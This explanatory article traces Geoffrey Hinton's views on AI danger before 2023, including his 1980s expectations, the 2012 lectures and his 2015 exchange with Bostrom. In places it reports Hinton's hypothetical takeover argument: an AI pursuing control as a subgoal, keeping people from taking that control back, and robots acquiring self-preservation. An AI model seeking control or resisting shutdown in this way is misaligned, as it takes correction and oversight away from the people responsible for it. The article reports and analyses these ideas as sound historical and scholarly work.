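# Geoffrey Hinton's views on AI danger before 2023

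## Who Geoffrey Hinton is and what is meant by AI danger

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist. His research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a person wrote, underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is the best-known scientist to warn that AI may one day take control away from people. He began doing so only in 2023, at the age of 75, after half a century in the field. His earlier views on the dangers are less clear, and a common account is that he worried in private for years and said nothing.

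Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and went to Edinburgh in 1972 for a doctorate in AI, which he received in 1978. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) then lists research posts at Sussex, at the University of California, San Diego, and at a psychology unit in Cambridge, followed by nearly five years on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University. He moved to the University of Toronto in July 1987 and has been based there since, apart from three years setting up a neuroscience unit in London. For most of this time, few computer scientists thought neural networks were worth pursuing. Hinton recalled in a June 2024 interview for a University of Edinburgh oral history that his doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, kept trying to talk him out of them, and that he kept promising to give up if he had no results in six months. That changed in 2012, when his students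 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, with his help, built a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs could. Google bought the three men's company for $44 million, according to Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), and Hinton worked at Google half-time from March 2013 until 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

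In May 2023 Hinton left Google and warned that AI could escape human control. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer thought so (quoted in DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023).

### How a neural network learns

In 1983 the journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton, then little known, for an article on AI. Wright (2026) explains in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* that most researchers at the time wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols according to rules. Hinton wanted to connect large numbers of simple units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. The network would learn by changing the strengths of its connections, without anyone writing the rules.

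A very small network shows how. Suppose three units stand in a chain, and their job is to indicate whether a photograph shows a bird. The first unit has the value 1 if the picture contains a beak-like shape and 0 if it does not. A connection of strength *a* carries that value to a middle unit, and a connection of strength *b* carries the result to an output unit, so that

output = *b* × *a* × input.

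The two strengths are the network's parameters. They start at arbitrary values, say *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. A photograph of a robin (input 1) then gives an output of 0.2. The right answer is 1, so the output is too low by 0.8.

Both parameters should go up, but not equally. A small increase in *b* raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because *a* is 0.5; a small increase in *a* raises it by only 0.4 times as much. The usual rule changes each parameter in proportion to the error multiplied by that parameter's influence on the output. If the proportion is one half, *b* rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 and *a* by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. The new values are 0.60 and 0.66, and the output for the same robin is now about 0.40. Two more rounds bring it to 0.67 and then to 0.91. A photograph of a platypus, which has a bill but should score 0, would push both parameters back down, and a network that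 is to cope with robins and platypuses alike needs more units and many more pictures. (Units in real networks also add up many inputs and apply a simple non-linear function to the sum. Without that step, extra layers would add nothing.)

In symbols, if *E* = ½(target − output)² measures the error, each parameter *w* changes by −η × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where η is the step size, one half in the example. Finding ∂*E*/∂*w* for every parameter in a large network is difficult because a connection near the input affects the output only through everything that comes after it, as *a* does here through *b*. Nudging each parameter in turn and measuring the effect would take a trillion trials for a single round of learning in a network with a trillion parameters. Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one sweep, working backwards from the error at the output. Hinton did not originate the method, but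 the 1986 *Nature* paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made it widely known.

Large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learn in the same way. The input is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for each possible next word, and the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Nobody supplies a dictionary or a grammar. In a 2018 lecture that Wright quotes, Hinton pointed out that such a system ends up with plenty of linguistic knowledge, but "it wasn't put in by people". This matters for danger too, because engineers write the learning procedure and can read every parameter after training, but they cannot tell from a list of a trillion numbers how the network will behave in a new situation.

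Hinton came to AI from psychology, and he wanted to understand how the brain works before he wanted to build anything. In Sana Labs' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he names a book by the psychologist Donald Hebb as an early influence. Hebb proposed in 1949 that people learn because the connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. These connections, called synapses, are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next. Hinton treats synapses and parameters as counterparts because the strength of a synapse changes with experience, as a parameter does.

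In October 2023, Hinton said that a person has about 100 trillion connections and that the biggest chatbots had about 1 trillion, as Fortune (2023) reported. If the number of connections limits a system's intelligence, the largest networks of that year were at one per cent of the human level, and those of earlier decades were even further below it. This comparison is crude because it leaves out how well each system uses its connections. Whether the brain has anything like backpropagation is also disputed, and Hinton has published on the question. The same figures can therefore support different conclusions, and they later played a part in his change of mind.

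### Human-level AI, superintelligence and timelines

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across perception, language, reasoning and action. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Superintelligence is a system much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Hinton often speaks more loosely of AI that is "smarter than us", which could mean anything from slightly past the human level to far beyond it. Two of his estimates may therefore differ partly because they refer to different levels of AI.

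In the 1970s, and to some extent in the 1980s, "AI" meant the symbolic approach, and neural networks were its rival, as Hinton explained in the University of Edinburgh interview. When neural networks began to work well, people started calling them AI, and he tried unsuccessfully to stop this. A sceptical remark from the young Hinton about AI's prospects may therefore refer only to symbolic programs and not show what he expected of neural networks.

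A timeline is an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. It needs a probability as well as a date, because "thirty years" could be someone's even-odds guess or the earliest date they take seriously. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in between five and 20 years. He then remembered that he had made this guess a year earlier, and changed it to between four and 19.

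### Misuse and takeover

In the same Nobel interview, Hinton divided the risks of AI into nearer-term and longer-term ones. With the nearer-term risks, "People are still in charge, but they're misusing it". His examples included fake videos that corrupt elections, more convincing phishing emails and the design of new viruses. The longer-term risks involved "these things taking over".

Misuse is harm that people or governments cause by using AI. A police force that tracks dissidents with face recognition misuses AI. An army also misuses AI when it sends out a lethal autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks people without a human decision, because commanders still chose to send it. Hinton's list of misuses includes lost jobs and software that copies old racial bias into parole decisions, even though nobody need intend these harms. In all these cases, people remain in control.

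Takeover is the loss of that control to AI systems that pursue ends of their own. Hinton thinks it could happen even if nobody builds a machine that wants power, because a system with an ordinary goal may be able to break it into subgoals. Some subgoals help with almost anything, and the most useful, in his view, is to get more control. A system told to clear a city's traffic jams will do better if it can operate the traffic lights, and better still if nobody can take the lights away from it. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that his "big worry" was that somebody would eventually give AI systems the power to set their own subgoals. A year later, in the University of Edinburgh interview, he added a second route. A robot in the physical world needs some built-in sense of self-preservation, or it will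 damage itself, and he thought this was the start of a "slippery path" towards desires of its own.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, disagrees. According to Hinton, LeCun argues that people will build these systems and so will be able to make them do what people want. Hinton answers that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good example he can think of is a baby and its mother, and it took a lot of evolution to produce it. This answer is weaker than it may look, since adults did not evolve to serve babies in the way that engineers design products to serve customers. But Hinton's position is that nobody knows what will happen, so he does not need to prove that control will fail. In the Nobel interview he used the word "crazy" both for people who are sure that all will be well and for people who are sure that AI will take over.

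Misuse and takeover require very different levels of AI ability. Misuse needs only a system that is good at something a malicious person wants done, and a drone that can recognise a face may be enough. Takeover, as Hinton describes it, needs systems that can outwit the people trying to stop them. Someone who believes human-level AI is fifty years away can consistently campaign against autonomous weapons today and leave takeover to a later generation. So a warning about weapons or surveillance from Hinton's years at Google doesn't show that he feared a takeover, nor does a relaxed remark about takeover show that he thought AI harmless.

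### What Hinton said then and what he remembers

Some of the evidence for Hinton's earlier views comes from interviews, lectures and overheard remarks recorded before 2023, such as his comment in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The rest comes from his recollections since the start of 2023, which include many of the most quotable lines. He said in the Nobel interview that he "always thought superintelligence was a long way off". He also told Lazarus, writing in the *Spectator*, that for 49 of his 50 years of work he had believed brains were better than digital systems.

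These recollections may well be accurate, but they are weaker evidence than a record from the time. "Always" covers half a century and gives no date to check. People also tend to remember the past in ways that fit what came later, and a man whom reporters ask every week how he changed his mind will settle on a way of telling it. Hinton's accounts of those meetings with his doctoral supervisor, for example, differ slightly. In 2019 he said, "Sometimes it ended in a shouting match, sometimes not," a line that Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* repeats from the *New York Times*. In 2024 he told the University of Edinburgh that almost all of their exchanges had been shouting matches, then corrected himself in the same sentence. He is frank about such limits, and elsewhere in that interview he passes on a story about Longuet-Higgins's schooldays and warns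 the interviewer to check it.

Documents can confirm or correct some of these memories. Hinton told the same interviewer about a 1973 program in which a neural network drew capital letters, and he had found the teletype printout of its run a couple of years before the interview. He offered no such support for his memory that nobody understood the talk he gave about it. In 2023 Wright reread the article that came out of his 1983 interview with Hinton and saw that he had pictured the future of neural networks almost backwards. Like most people in AI, he had assumed that humans would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Wright doubts that even Hinton fully foresaw that future then. Without the article, both men could easily have remembered the conversation as more prophetic than it was.

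Hinton's recollections seldom flatter him. He has said that he wishes he had worried about the existential threat sooner, and in an interview with The New Yorker he called himself "a kind of latecomer" to the risks. His general story is believable because people more often exaggerate their foresight than their lack of it, but it doesn't establish what he thought in any particular year.

Contemporary statements are also imperfect evidence. Reporters chose which of Hinton's sentences to print, and for ten years he worked for a company with a large stake in AI. Most importantly, he may have said less than he believed. If he gave no public warning of an AI takeover in some year, he may have seen no reason for one, or he may have been worried and kept it to himself. Telling these possibilities apart requires more specific evidence, such as a dated forecast with his reasons for it, or an unguarded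 remark.

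## Hinton's politics and expectations before he joined Google, to 2012

Hinton's earliest known ethical objection to anything in AI was to its military funding. When he became a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, in 1982, the Department of Defense (DOD) paid for much of the AI research in the United States. In 2017 he told the Daily Telegraph that a penny on his office door there had been altered to read "In DOD we trust" instead of "In God we trust". He left for Toronto in 1987, partly because of the military funding.

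Pittsburgh suited him in other ways. In the Sana Labs interview he recalls going into the lab at about nine on a Saturday night, before he had made any friends, and finding it "swarming" with students who all believed their next piece of work would change computer science. England had been nothing like that. But British AI had run on civilian money, so he knew from experience that a government could pay for AI without going through its armed forces. He told the University of Edinburgh that it had been the only well-funded AI centre in Britain when he arrived as a student, and that its funds came from the Science Research Council.

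According to Rothman, Hinton said that he and his second wife, the molecular biologist Rosalind Zalin, also moved to Toronto partly because she loathed Ronald Reagan. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research made him a fellow that year, too. It is impossible to say now how much the military money mattered compared with these other reasons, but objecting to it fitted his politics. He described himself in those years as a "socialist professor", though he did not share the Stalinism of his father, who welcomed the Soviet tanks into Prague in 1968, and he told Rothman that he hated "faiths of all kinds". He remained unsympathetic to the security services, and later replied "Snowden is my hero" to a long note from a Canadian intelligence agency.

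The joke on the penny is about who was paying. Hinton objected to the military as a funder and to what it would want the results for, and his later statements on weapons point the same way. He did not object to machine intelligence as such. He continued the same research in Toronto for another 25 years, which would have been strange if he had thought the machines themselves were the danger. The move could not keep his work from the Pentagon, since he published it and anyone could read it, but he could refuse the Pentagon's money.

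Hinton told the penny story thirty years after the event, so he may have misremembered some details. But he told it six years before he became known for warning that AI might take over, when he had no obvious reason to make his younger self look worried about AI.

### A project for the next century

Hinton had wanted to find out how the brain learns since he was at Cambridge. He took physiology there because the course promised to explain the brain, but he told Sana Labs that it was "very disappointing". Decades later, his online course with Srivastava and Swersky, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (2012), still listed understanding how the brain works as the first reason for studying neural computation. When Maclean's asked him in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* (2016) whether he had ever thought of quitting, he answered that the brain must do it somehow,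 but that it "sure as hell doesn't work the way normal computer programs work".

The Boltzmann machine, which he and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983, gives an idea of the kind of answer he wanted. It is a network of units that are either on or off, and it learns in two phases. Suppose it is learning about faces. In the waking phase it receives real faces, and the connection between any two units that are on together gets slightly stronger. In the sleeping phase it receives nothing and produces faces of its own, and the connection between any two units that are on together gets slightly weaker. In symbols, the connection *w* between units *i* and *j* changes by

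Δ*w* = ε × (how often *i* and *j* are on together awake − how often they are on together asleep),

where ε is a small step size. If one unit stands for bushy eyebrows and the other for a crooked nose, and the pair is on together in 30% of the real faces but 50% of the dreamt ones, the connection weakens in proportion to the difference of 0.2. Learning stops when the dreams have the same statistics as the real thing. Nobody tells the network whether it is right, and each connection needs to know only about the two units it joins, as a synapse might. These are attractive features in a theory of the brain. They did not add up to a useful product, and Hinton told Rothman that the neural networks of those decades "just couldn't do anything better than a child could".

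Rothman writes that Hinton thought of himself as part of a project that might come to fruition a century later, after his death. The wording is Rothman's, but he told Chip Scanlan, who annotated the profile for Nieman Storyboard, that he based the paragraph very heavily on Hinton's summary of his own life in their first conversation. Hinton was recalling his earlier views in 2023, when the speed of recent progress was on his mind, and a long earlier timeline makes a sharper contrast with that speed.

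In a talk to personnel managers in late 2024, Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he also recalled that when he and David Rumelhart began to use backpropagation in the 1980s, they thought "this is going to solve everything" and could see no limits to it. The results then disappointed them, and they did not understand why. Both recollections can be true if his estimate of a century dates from the long stretch after that disappointment, and he was briefly much more hopeful in the mid-1980s.

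He now gives two causes for the disappointment. One is that for about 30 years researchers used the wrong input-output function, the rule that turns the sum of a unit's inputs into its output. They usually chose an S-shaped curve called the logistic function, whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the learning signal by that slope at every layer as it works back from the output. Over ten layers, this alone can shrink the signal by a factor of about a million (4^10), so the earliest connections hardly change. The function that later replaced it outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is one whenever the unit is active, so multiplying by it doesn't shrink the signal.

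The larger cause was scale. The networks needed far more connections, data and computing power, and Hinton told Valence that if he had said in the 1980s that a network a million times bigger would work, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse". If computing power doubles every two years, a million-fold increase takes twenty doublings, or forty years, from 1986 to 2026. Hinton did not know in the 1980s that size was the main obstacle. If he had, he could have worked out a horizon well short of a century.

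Hinton probably gave little thought to AI takeover in these years, because he was thinking on a horizon of a hundred years and his networks could not yet outdo a child. There was no system to make safe and no evidence about how one would behave. Military funding was a more immediate question, since it affected his next grant application and he could respond to it by choosing where to work. That he gave takeover little thought is an inference from his stated expectations, as he is not on record as having considered it and dismissed it in those years.

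The nearest thing to a remark by Hinton on AI danger from these years is his reaction to *The Terminator*, in which a military computer called Skynet sets out to destroy humanity. Rothman reports that when Hinton saw the film in the 1980s, he wasn't bothered that Skynet was a neural network and was pleased to see the technology portrayed as promising. The memory may combine two films, since the 1984 original presents Skynet as a defence computer and the well-known line about a "neural net processor" comes from the 1991 sequel. If the 1980s date is right, Hinton can't have been relaxed only because he thought powerful AI was far off, because in those years he and Rumelhart expected backpropagation to solve everything. Perhaps he just didn't take the film very seriously.

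### Speech in 2009, photographs in 2012

Practical success came first in speech recognition. Hinton told Maclean's in 2016 that a couple of graduate students in his lab had taken a few months in 2009 to build a neural network slightly better than the existing technology, which many people had worked on for 30 years. He said it became obvious to "the smart people at that point" that neural networks would wipe out the older method, which they had done by 2016.

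One of the error rates that Hinton gave Maclean's is probably wrong. He said that Google put the method into its Android phones in 2012, reducing the share of words the phones got wrong to about 26%, and that his students cut errors from 26% to 16% the same year. The drop from 26% to 16% comes from the image contest, in which Alex Krizhevsky's network competed with other programs at naming the objects in photographs. The 26% figure for phones does not fit what Hinton had taught in 2012. In a table of speech results from Hinton and colleagues, the neural network for Google voice search got 12.3% of words wrong, "and falling". Most likely the image figure ended up in the sentence about phones by mistake, either in the conversation or when the magazine condensed it.

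| Task | Errors, neural network | Errors, older method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Microsoft) | 18.5% | 27.4% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Broadcast news (IBM) | 17.5% | 18.8% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Voice search (Google) | 12.3% | 16.0% | Hinton and colleagues |
| Objects in photographs, 2012 | about 16% | about 26% | Maclean's |

In speech recognition, the network removed only about 7% of the errors on broadcast news, but about a third on telephone conversations. The older method needed 2,000 hours of recorded telephone speech to reach an error rate of 18.6%, and the network had done better with 309 hours. In the image contest the network removed nearly 40% of the errors, and Hinton told Maclean's that the error rate later fell to about 4%.

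All of these systems were far smaller than a brain. One of the speech networks that Hinton drew for the course had layers of 2,000 units, and five of its layers of connections held 20 million parameters. Hinton later put the number of connections in a person's brain at 100 trillion, which is five million times as many.

He also thought that the winning design for images had a basic flaw. Krizhevsky's network was convolutional, so it looked for the same small features all over a picture. It then pooled the results, recording that a nose was somewhere in a region but losing its exact position. The last lecture of Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues' *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* has a slide headed "Why convolutional neural networks are doomed". Without the exact positions, Hinton argued, a network cannot tell whose face it is looking at, and it cannot recognise a shape from a radically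 new viewpoint, as a person can after seeing it once. Convolutional networks went on to dominate image recognition for most of the following decade, so "doomed" was premature. But because he wrote the slide at the time, rather than recalling his views later, it is good evidence that he thought the method fell far short of human vision even in the year of his greatest practical success.

### The fog of progress

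The same lecture ends with "The fog of progress", a talk that is Hinton's clearest statement from this period about the future. The course's list of *Video Lectures* shows it as the last item, optional and three minutes long.

Hinton asked students to imagine driving at night behind another car. In clear air, the light from its tail-lights spreads out as it travels, so the brightness falls with the square of the distance, and a car ten times as far away looks a hundred times dimmer. Fog also absorbs a fixed fraction of the light over each equal stretch of road. Suppose it absorbs half the light every 100 metres. A car one kilometre away then looks about 51,000 times dimmer than a car at 100 metres, because spreading dims its light by a factor of 100 and the extra 900 metres of fog halve it nine times. A driver who relies on the clear-air rule expects to see the car but can't, and Hinton wrote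 that "this kills people."

Hinton thought technology looks much the same to a forecaster. It changes slowly in the short term, so in 2012 anyone could make a good guess about what would be in the iPhone 6, which came out two years later. Further out, our view of the future "hits a wall". Hinton and colleagues called the long-term future of neural networks "a total mystery", but thought it highly probable that big, deep networks would do "amazing things" in the next five years.

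Hinton blamed the wall on exponential progress. Exponential growth is easy to predict for as long as it continues at a known rate, but nobody knows the exact rate, and small errors in it compound. If one forecaster assumes growth of 40% a year and another assumes 60%, their forecasts differ by only 14% after one year, but by a factor of two after five years and a factor of about 55 after thirty.

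The fog comparison undermines the century-long horizon. A driver who can't see the next car in fog can't conclude that it is far away. Likewise, someone who regards the long-term future as a total mystery has no more reason to be confident that human-level AI is a hundred years off than that it is twenty years off, and might well decide to slow down. Hinton did not draw that lesson in 2012, but used the fog to explain why he would not make long-term forecasts. He did so again in later interviews, when he refused to look more than five years ahead.

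His short-range forecast held up well, and he now accepts that the more distant future was as hard to predict as he had claimed. He told Valence in 2024 that even neural network enthusiasts in 2010 would not have believed that a system like GPT-4, "not a very good expert, but an expert at everything", could exist within 14 years.

Another part of the same lecture comes close to a theme in later arguments about AI takeover, machines that improve other machines. Building a neural network requires choosing settings such as the number of layers and the size of the learning steps. Hinton described a program that uses the results so far to predict how well untried settings would do, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and then tries the settings with the largest expected improvement. He presented the program as a convenience, teaching that with enough computing power it does this much better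 than a person, who cannot keep 50 experiments in mind and will try harder for a favourite method.

Neither that lecture nor Rothman's account of Hinton's years at Carnegie Mellon and early years in Toronto contains a warning of a takeover. The titles of his recorded talks don't hint at one either. *Biographical Information*, a page on his university website, lists *The Next Generation of Neural Networks* (2007), *Recent Developments in Deep Learning* (2010), *Brains, Sex and Machine Learning* (2012) and a 2007 workshop talk on how a brain might do backpropagation. Titles are weak evidence, since a speaker can mention the far future in passing in any lecture, and an old newspaper interview or letter could still contain a warning.

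## The "too sweet" remark of May 2015

Hinton's best-known early remark about the dangers of AI comes from a conversation in London on 22 May 2015, two years after he joined Google. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked him why he worked on a technology that he expected governments to abuse. Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The reporter Raffi Khatchadourian heard the exchange and published it that November in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article about Bostrom.

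### The conference

Both men spoke at a one-day conference on machine learning at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Hinton gave the keynote to more than 150 people from industry, universities, government and the press, according to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2015). Bostrom sat on a panel about the longer term. He ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and a year earlier he had published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea of an AI takeover to a wide audience. The Royal Society's *Machine learning conference report* records that he called for a field of research on the "control problem", the problem of how to make a machine do what people want once it is much more intelligent than they are.

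The journalist Wendy Grossman wrote in *The end* (2015) that, of the speakers, only Bostrom seemed worried that superintelligent machines might prefer to run things to suit themselves. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind came closest to the subject, but he was describing an ambition to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

Hinton's keynote was technical. He showed a network that wrote captions for photographs. It had described a picture of a sleeping toddler with a soft toy as a child "holding" a stuffed animal. Hinton asked whether the network had seen that the child was holding the toy, or had recognised a child and a toy and guessed the most likely word to put between them. The trade magazine Computing reported the talk as good news for document search. Anyone who heard only the keynote would have thought he was an optimist with some doubts about what his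 programs understood.

Hinton also said, according to the Royal Society, that government money for turning science into products had, if anything, slowed deep learning down. "What was important was curiosity driven research," he said. Later that day, in his "too sweet" remark to Bostrom, he gave a less comfortable version of the same idea about why people do research.

### What Hinton and Bostrom said

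As the conference wound down, Khatchadourian saw the two men talking in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless".

Bostrom asked whether Hinton meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it "to terrorize people". Khatchadourian adds that Hinton thought agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, were already trying to abuse similar technology.

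Bostrom asked Hinton why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton smiled awkwardly after answering that he could give "the usual arguments", but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

As the scientists moved towards the refreshments, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child trying to control its parents. A baby does manage it with its mother, he said, thanks to "biological hardwiring", but otherwise "there is not a good track record of less intelligent things" controlling more intelligent ones. Khatchadourian thought Hinton was about to say more when another scientist called everyone to drinks.

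Khatchadourian is the only source for this exchange, since the Royal Society's report covers only the talks. But he was a reporter who had come to observe Bostrom, he published within six months, and the New Yorker is known for checking its facts. His account is therefore much better evidence than anything Hinton has recalled since 2023. The exchange was also less private than its reputation suggests. Hinton was speaking in a crowd, he answered the last question from a journalist, and the magazine published his words that same year.

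### What "hopeless" meant

Bostrom had used the word "hopeless" earlier that day, before Hinton did. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom divided opinion on controlling a superintelligent machine into two camps, people who think it is hopeless and people who think it is easy, and complained that both conclude nobody needs to make an effort now.

Simple arithmetic supports his complaint. A research programme that raised the chance of keeping control from 5% to 10% would do as much good as one that raised it from 90% to 95%. A pessimist therefore has no less reason to support the research than an optimist, unless he thinks it wouldn't change the odds at all, which very few people could know about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

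When Hinton placed himself in a "camp", he was most likely using Bostrom's division and saying that he thought control was hopeless. But Bostrom himself wasn't sure what Hinton meant, so he asked. Hinton explained himself entirely in terms of politics, and by that explanation his despair was about misuse.

He probably meant both. He used the word in a discussion of control, and politics was the first reason he gave when Bostrom pressed him. The political reason is easy to believe because his hero was Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013. Minutes later, when Khatchadourian asked him directly about control, his answer about the child and the parents was just as gloomy. That answer shows what he thought about takeover, even if "hopeless" referred only to governments.

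Hinton did not put a number on his hopelessness. He now gives AI a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, according to Fortune (2026). The two statements don't contradict each other, because people could lose control of AI without dying out. But "hopeless" sounds much bleaker than the figure he gave after he became famous for his worries about AI.

### The child and the parents

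Hinton's 2015 answer on control is almost exactly the one he has given the public since 2023. He had doubts about control at least eight years before he left Google, so his alarm in 2023 did not come from discovering that control would be difficult. In 2015 he also gave a date that put the problem beyond his own lifetime.

The track record is more mixed than Hinton allowed. Less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones through rank, money and law. He could reply that the differences in intelligence between people are small, and that a superintelligent machine might get around any rule people made for it. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a harder case for him. This single-celled parasite has no intelligence, but it makes infected mice and rats less afraid of cats, whose guts it breeds in. It can do this because it gets inside the animal's brain. Engineers have that kind of access to a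 neural network, though they can't yet use it with any precision.

Hinton's own exception works similarly, because the mother's brain is hardwired to make her baby's crying hard to ignore. In 2015 he mentioned the exception as an aside that limited the general rule. Ten years later he returned to it as a possible solution, telling Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that people should design superintelligent systems to care about them as a mother cares for her infant.

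### Oppenheimer's sentence

The word "sweet" reminded Khatchadourian of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In April 1954, a board of the US Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. According to the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it", and leave the argument about its use until the technical work has succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

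Oppenheimer was explaining why he had changed his mind about a different weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, when nobody had a workable design. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found one, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. He told the board he could not imagine the committee taking the same tone if it had known in 1949 what physicists knew by 1951.

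The comparison fits Hinton in that both men said the pleasure of the work moved them. It fits less well in other ways. Hinton's answer is the more troubling in one respect, because Oppenheimer described scientists who build first and argue later, while Hinton had already done the arguing, decided that the results would probably be bad, and still intended to continue.

Oppenheimer, unlike Hinton, was talking about a weapon, which had no use except to destroy or to threaten destruction. Hinton's "discovery" may not have been human-level AI. He had wanted since his student days to find out how the brain learns. If that was the discovery he found too sweet to give up, then dangerous machines were a side effect of his search. Khatchadourian did not print any follow-up question that would settle this.

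In 2015 it was Khatchadourian who drew the parallel with Oppenheimer. In the conversation as he reports it, Hinton used the word "sweet" but did not mention Oppenheimer. Eight years later, Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that whenever people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, Hinton himself used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line about going ahead with something "technically sweet". Metz added that Hinton no longer said it.

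The two accounts are compatible. Hinton may have been alluding to Oppenheimer when he answered Bostrom, and expected Bostrom to notice. Or he may have read Khatchadourian's article, liked the comparison and begun to use it. He may also have come to remember his own sentence in Oppenheimer's words, since by 2023 the two had appeared together in print for years. If the *New York Times* version is accurate, it implies that people asked him the question more than once, and that he had a stock reply in which he accepted that the work might be dangerous.

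### The interview of the day before

On 21 May 2015, the day before the conference, the *Guardian* published an interview by its science correspondent Hannah Devlin in which Hinton was much more cheerful. Android Authority (2015) summarised him the next day as saying that Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation, and that computers could have something like human common sense within a decade. Hinton saw no reason why people should not come to think of a computer as a friend.

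His confidence came from what he called thought vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and a network can represent a word by a vector in such a way that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Hinton's example for the *Guardian* was that if you take the vector for Paris, subtract the vector for France and add the vector for Italy, you get Rome. A toy version with three numbers per word shows why:

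| Word | French | Italian | Capital city |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Italy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rome | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Paris minus France is (0, 0, 0.8). The French part has cancelled, leaving roughly the idea of being a capital. Adding Italy gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), which is Rome.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, none of them labelled "capital city" or anything similar. The network learns the numbers from text by backpropagation. The sum lands near Rome, not exactly on it, so the program looks for the closest word. It usually excludes the three words that went into the sum, because one of them is often the closest. Still, the network learned the relation between countries and their capitals from the way people use the words, without anyone specifying it.

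Hinton wanted to do the same with whole sentences. In the translation system he described at the Royal Society, one network reads an English sentence one word at a time and produces a single vector that stands for the thought. A second network starts from that vector and produces the sentence in French. Backpropagation trains both networks together on pairs of translated sentences. It sends errors in the French back through the French network and the thought vector into the English network, so the vector comes to hold the information needed for translation. On a medium-sized collection of text, the system worked about as well as the older method of looking up phrases in a huge store of earlier translations, and it was improving much faster.

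A document then becomes a sequence of thought vectors. BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) quotes Hinton telling the conference that converting a sentence into its meaning would let Google "do much better searches". His larger hope was that a network could learn which thoughts tend to follow others. Someone who reads that it began to rain, and then that Anna ran for the bus shelter, does not need to be told why she ran. A network that could predict the second thought from the first would have learned a little of the same knowledge. Hinton called this natural reasoning, and meant the same thing by common sense.

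Hinton expected some things to take longer. "Irony is going to be hard to get," he said, because you have to master the literal first. Digital Trends quotes him as adding that Americans don't get irony either, so "Computers are going to reach the level of Americans before Brits". His forecast about common sense and conversation was a good one. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots, and some had become attached to them.

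The *Guardian* also asked about Elon Musk, who had recently called AI the greatest existential threat to humanity. Hinton said he was more scared about things that had already happened. "The NSA is already bugging everything that everybody does," he said, according to IFLScience, which quotes him more fully. He was scared that improving the technology would help the NSA misuse it more, and added, "I'd be more worried about that than about autonomous killer robots." He made these remarks in the interview, which was published before his Royal Society talk, and not at the end of the talk, as Digital Trends reports.

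He told two journalists much the same thing about the NSA in two days, and one of them published it at once in a national newspaper, so he was open about his fear of political misuse. He also told Khatchadourian that he doubted whether people could control a more intelligent machine, but the *Guardian*'s printed interview does not include that doubt. A reader of the *Guardian* would have concluded that he thought Musk's worry was misplaced. In his remark about killer robots, though, he only ranked two dangers and did not dismiss either.

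### How 2070 compares with other estimates

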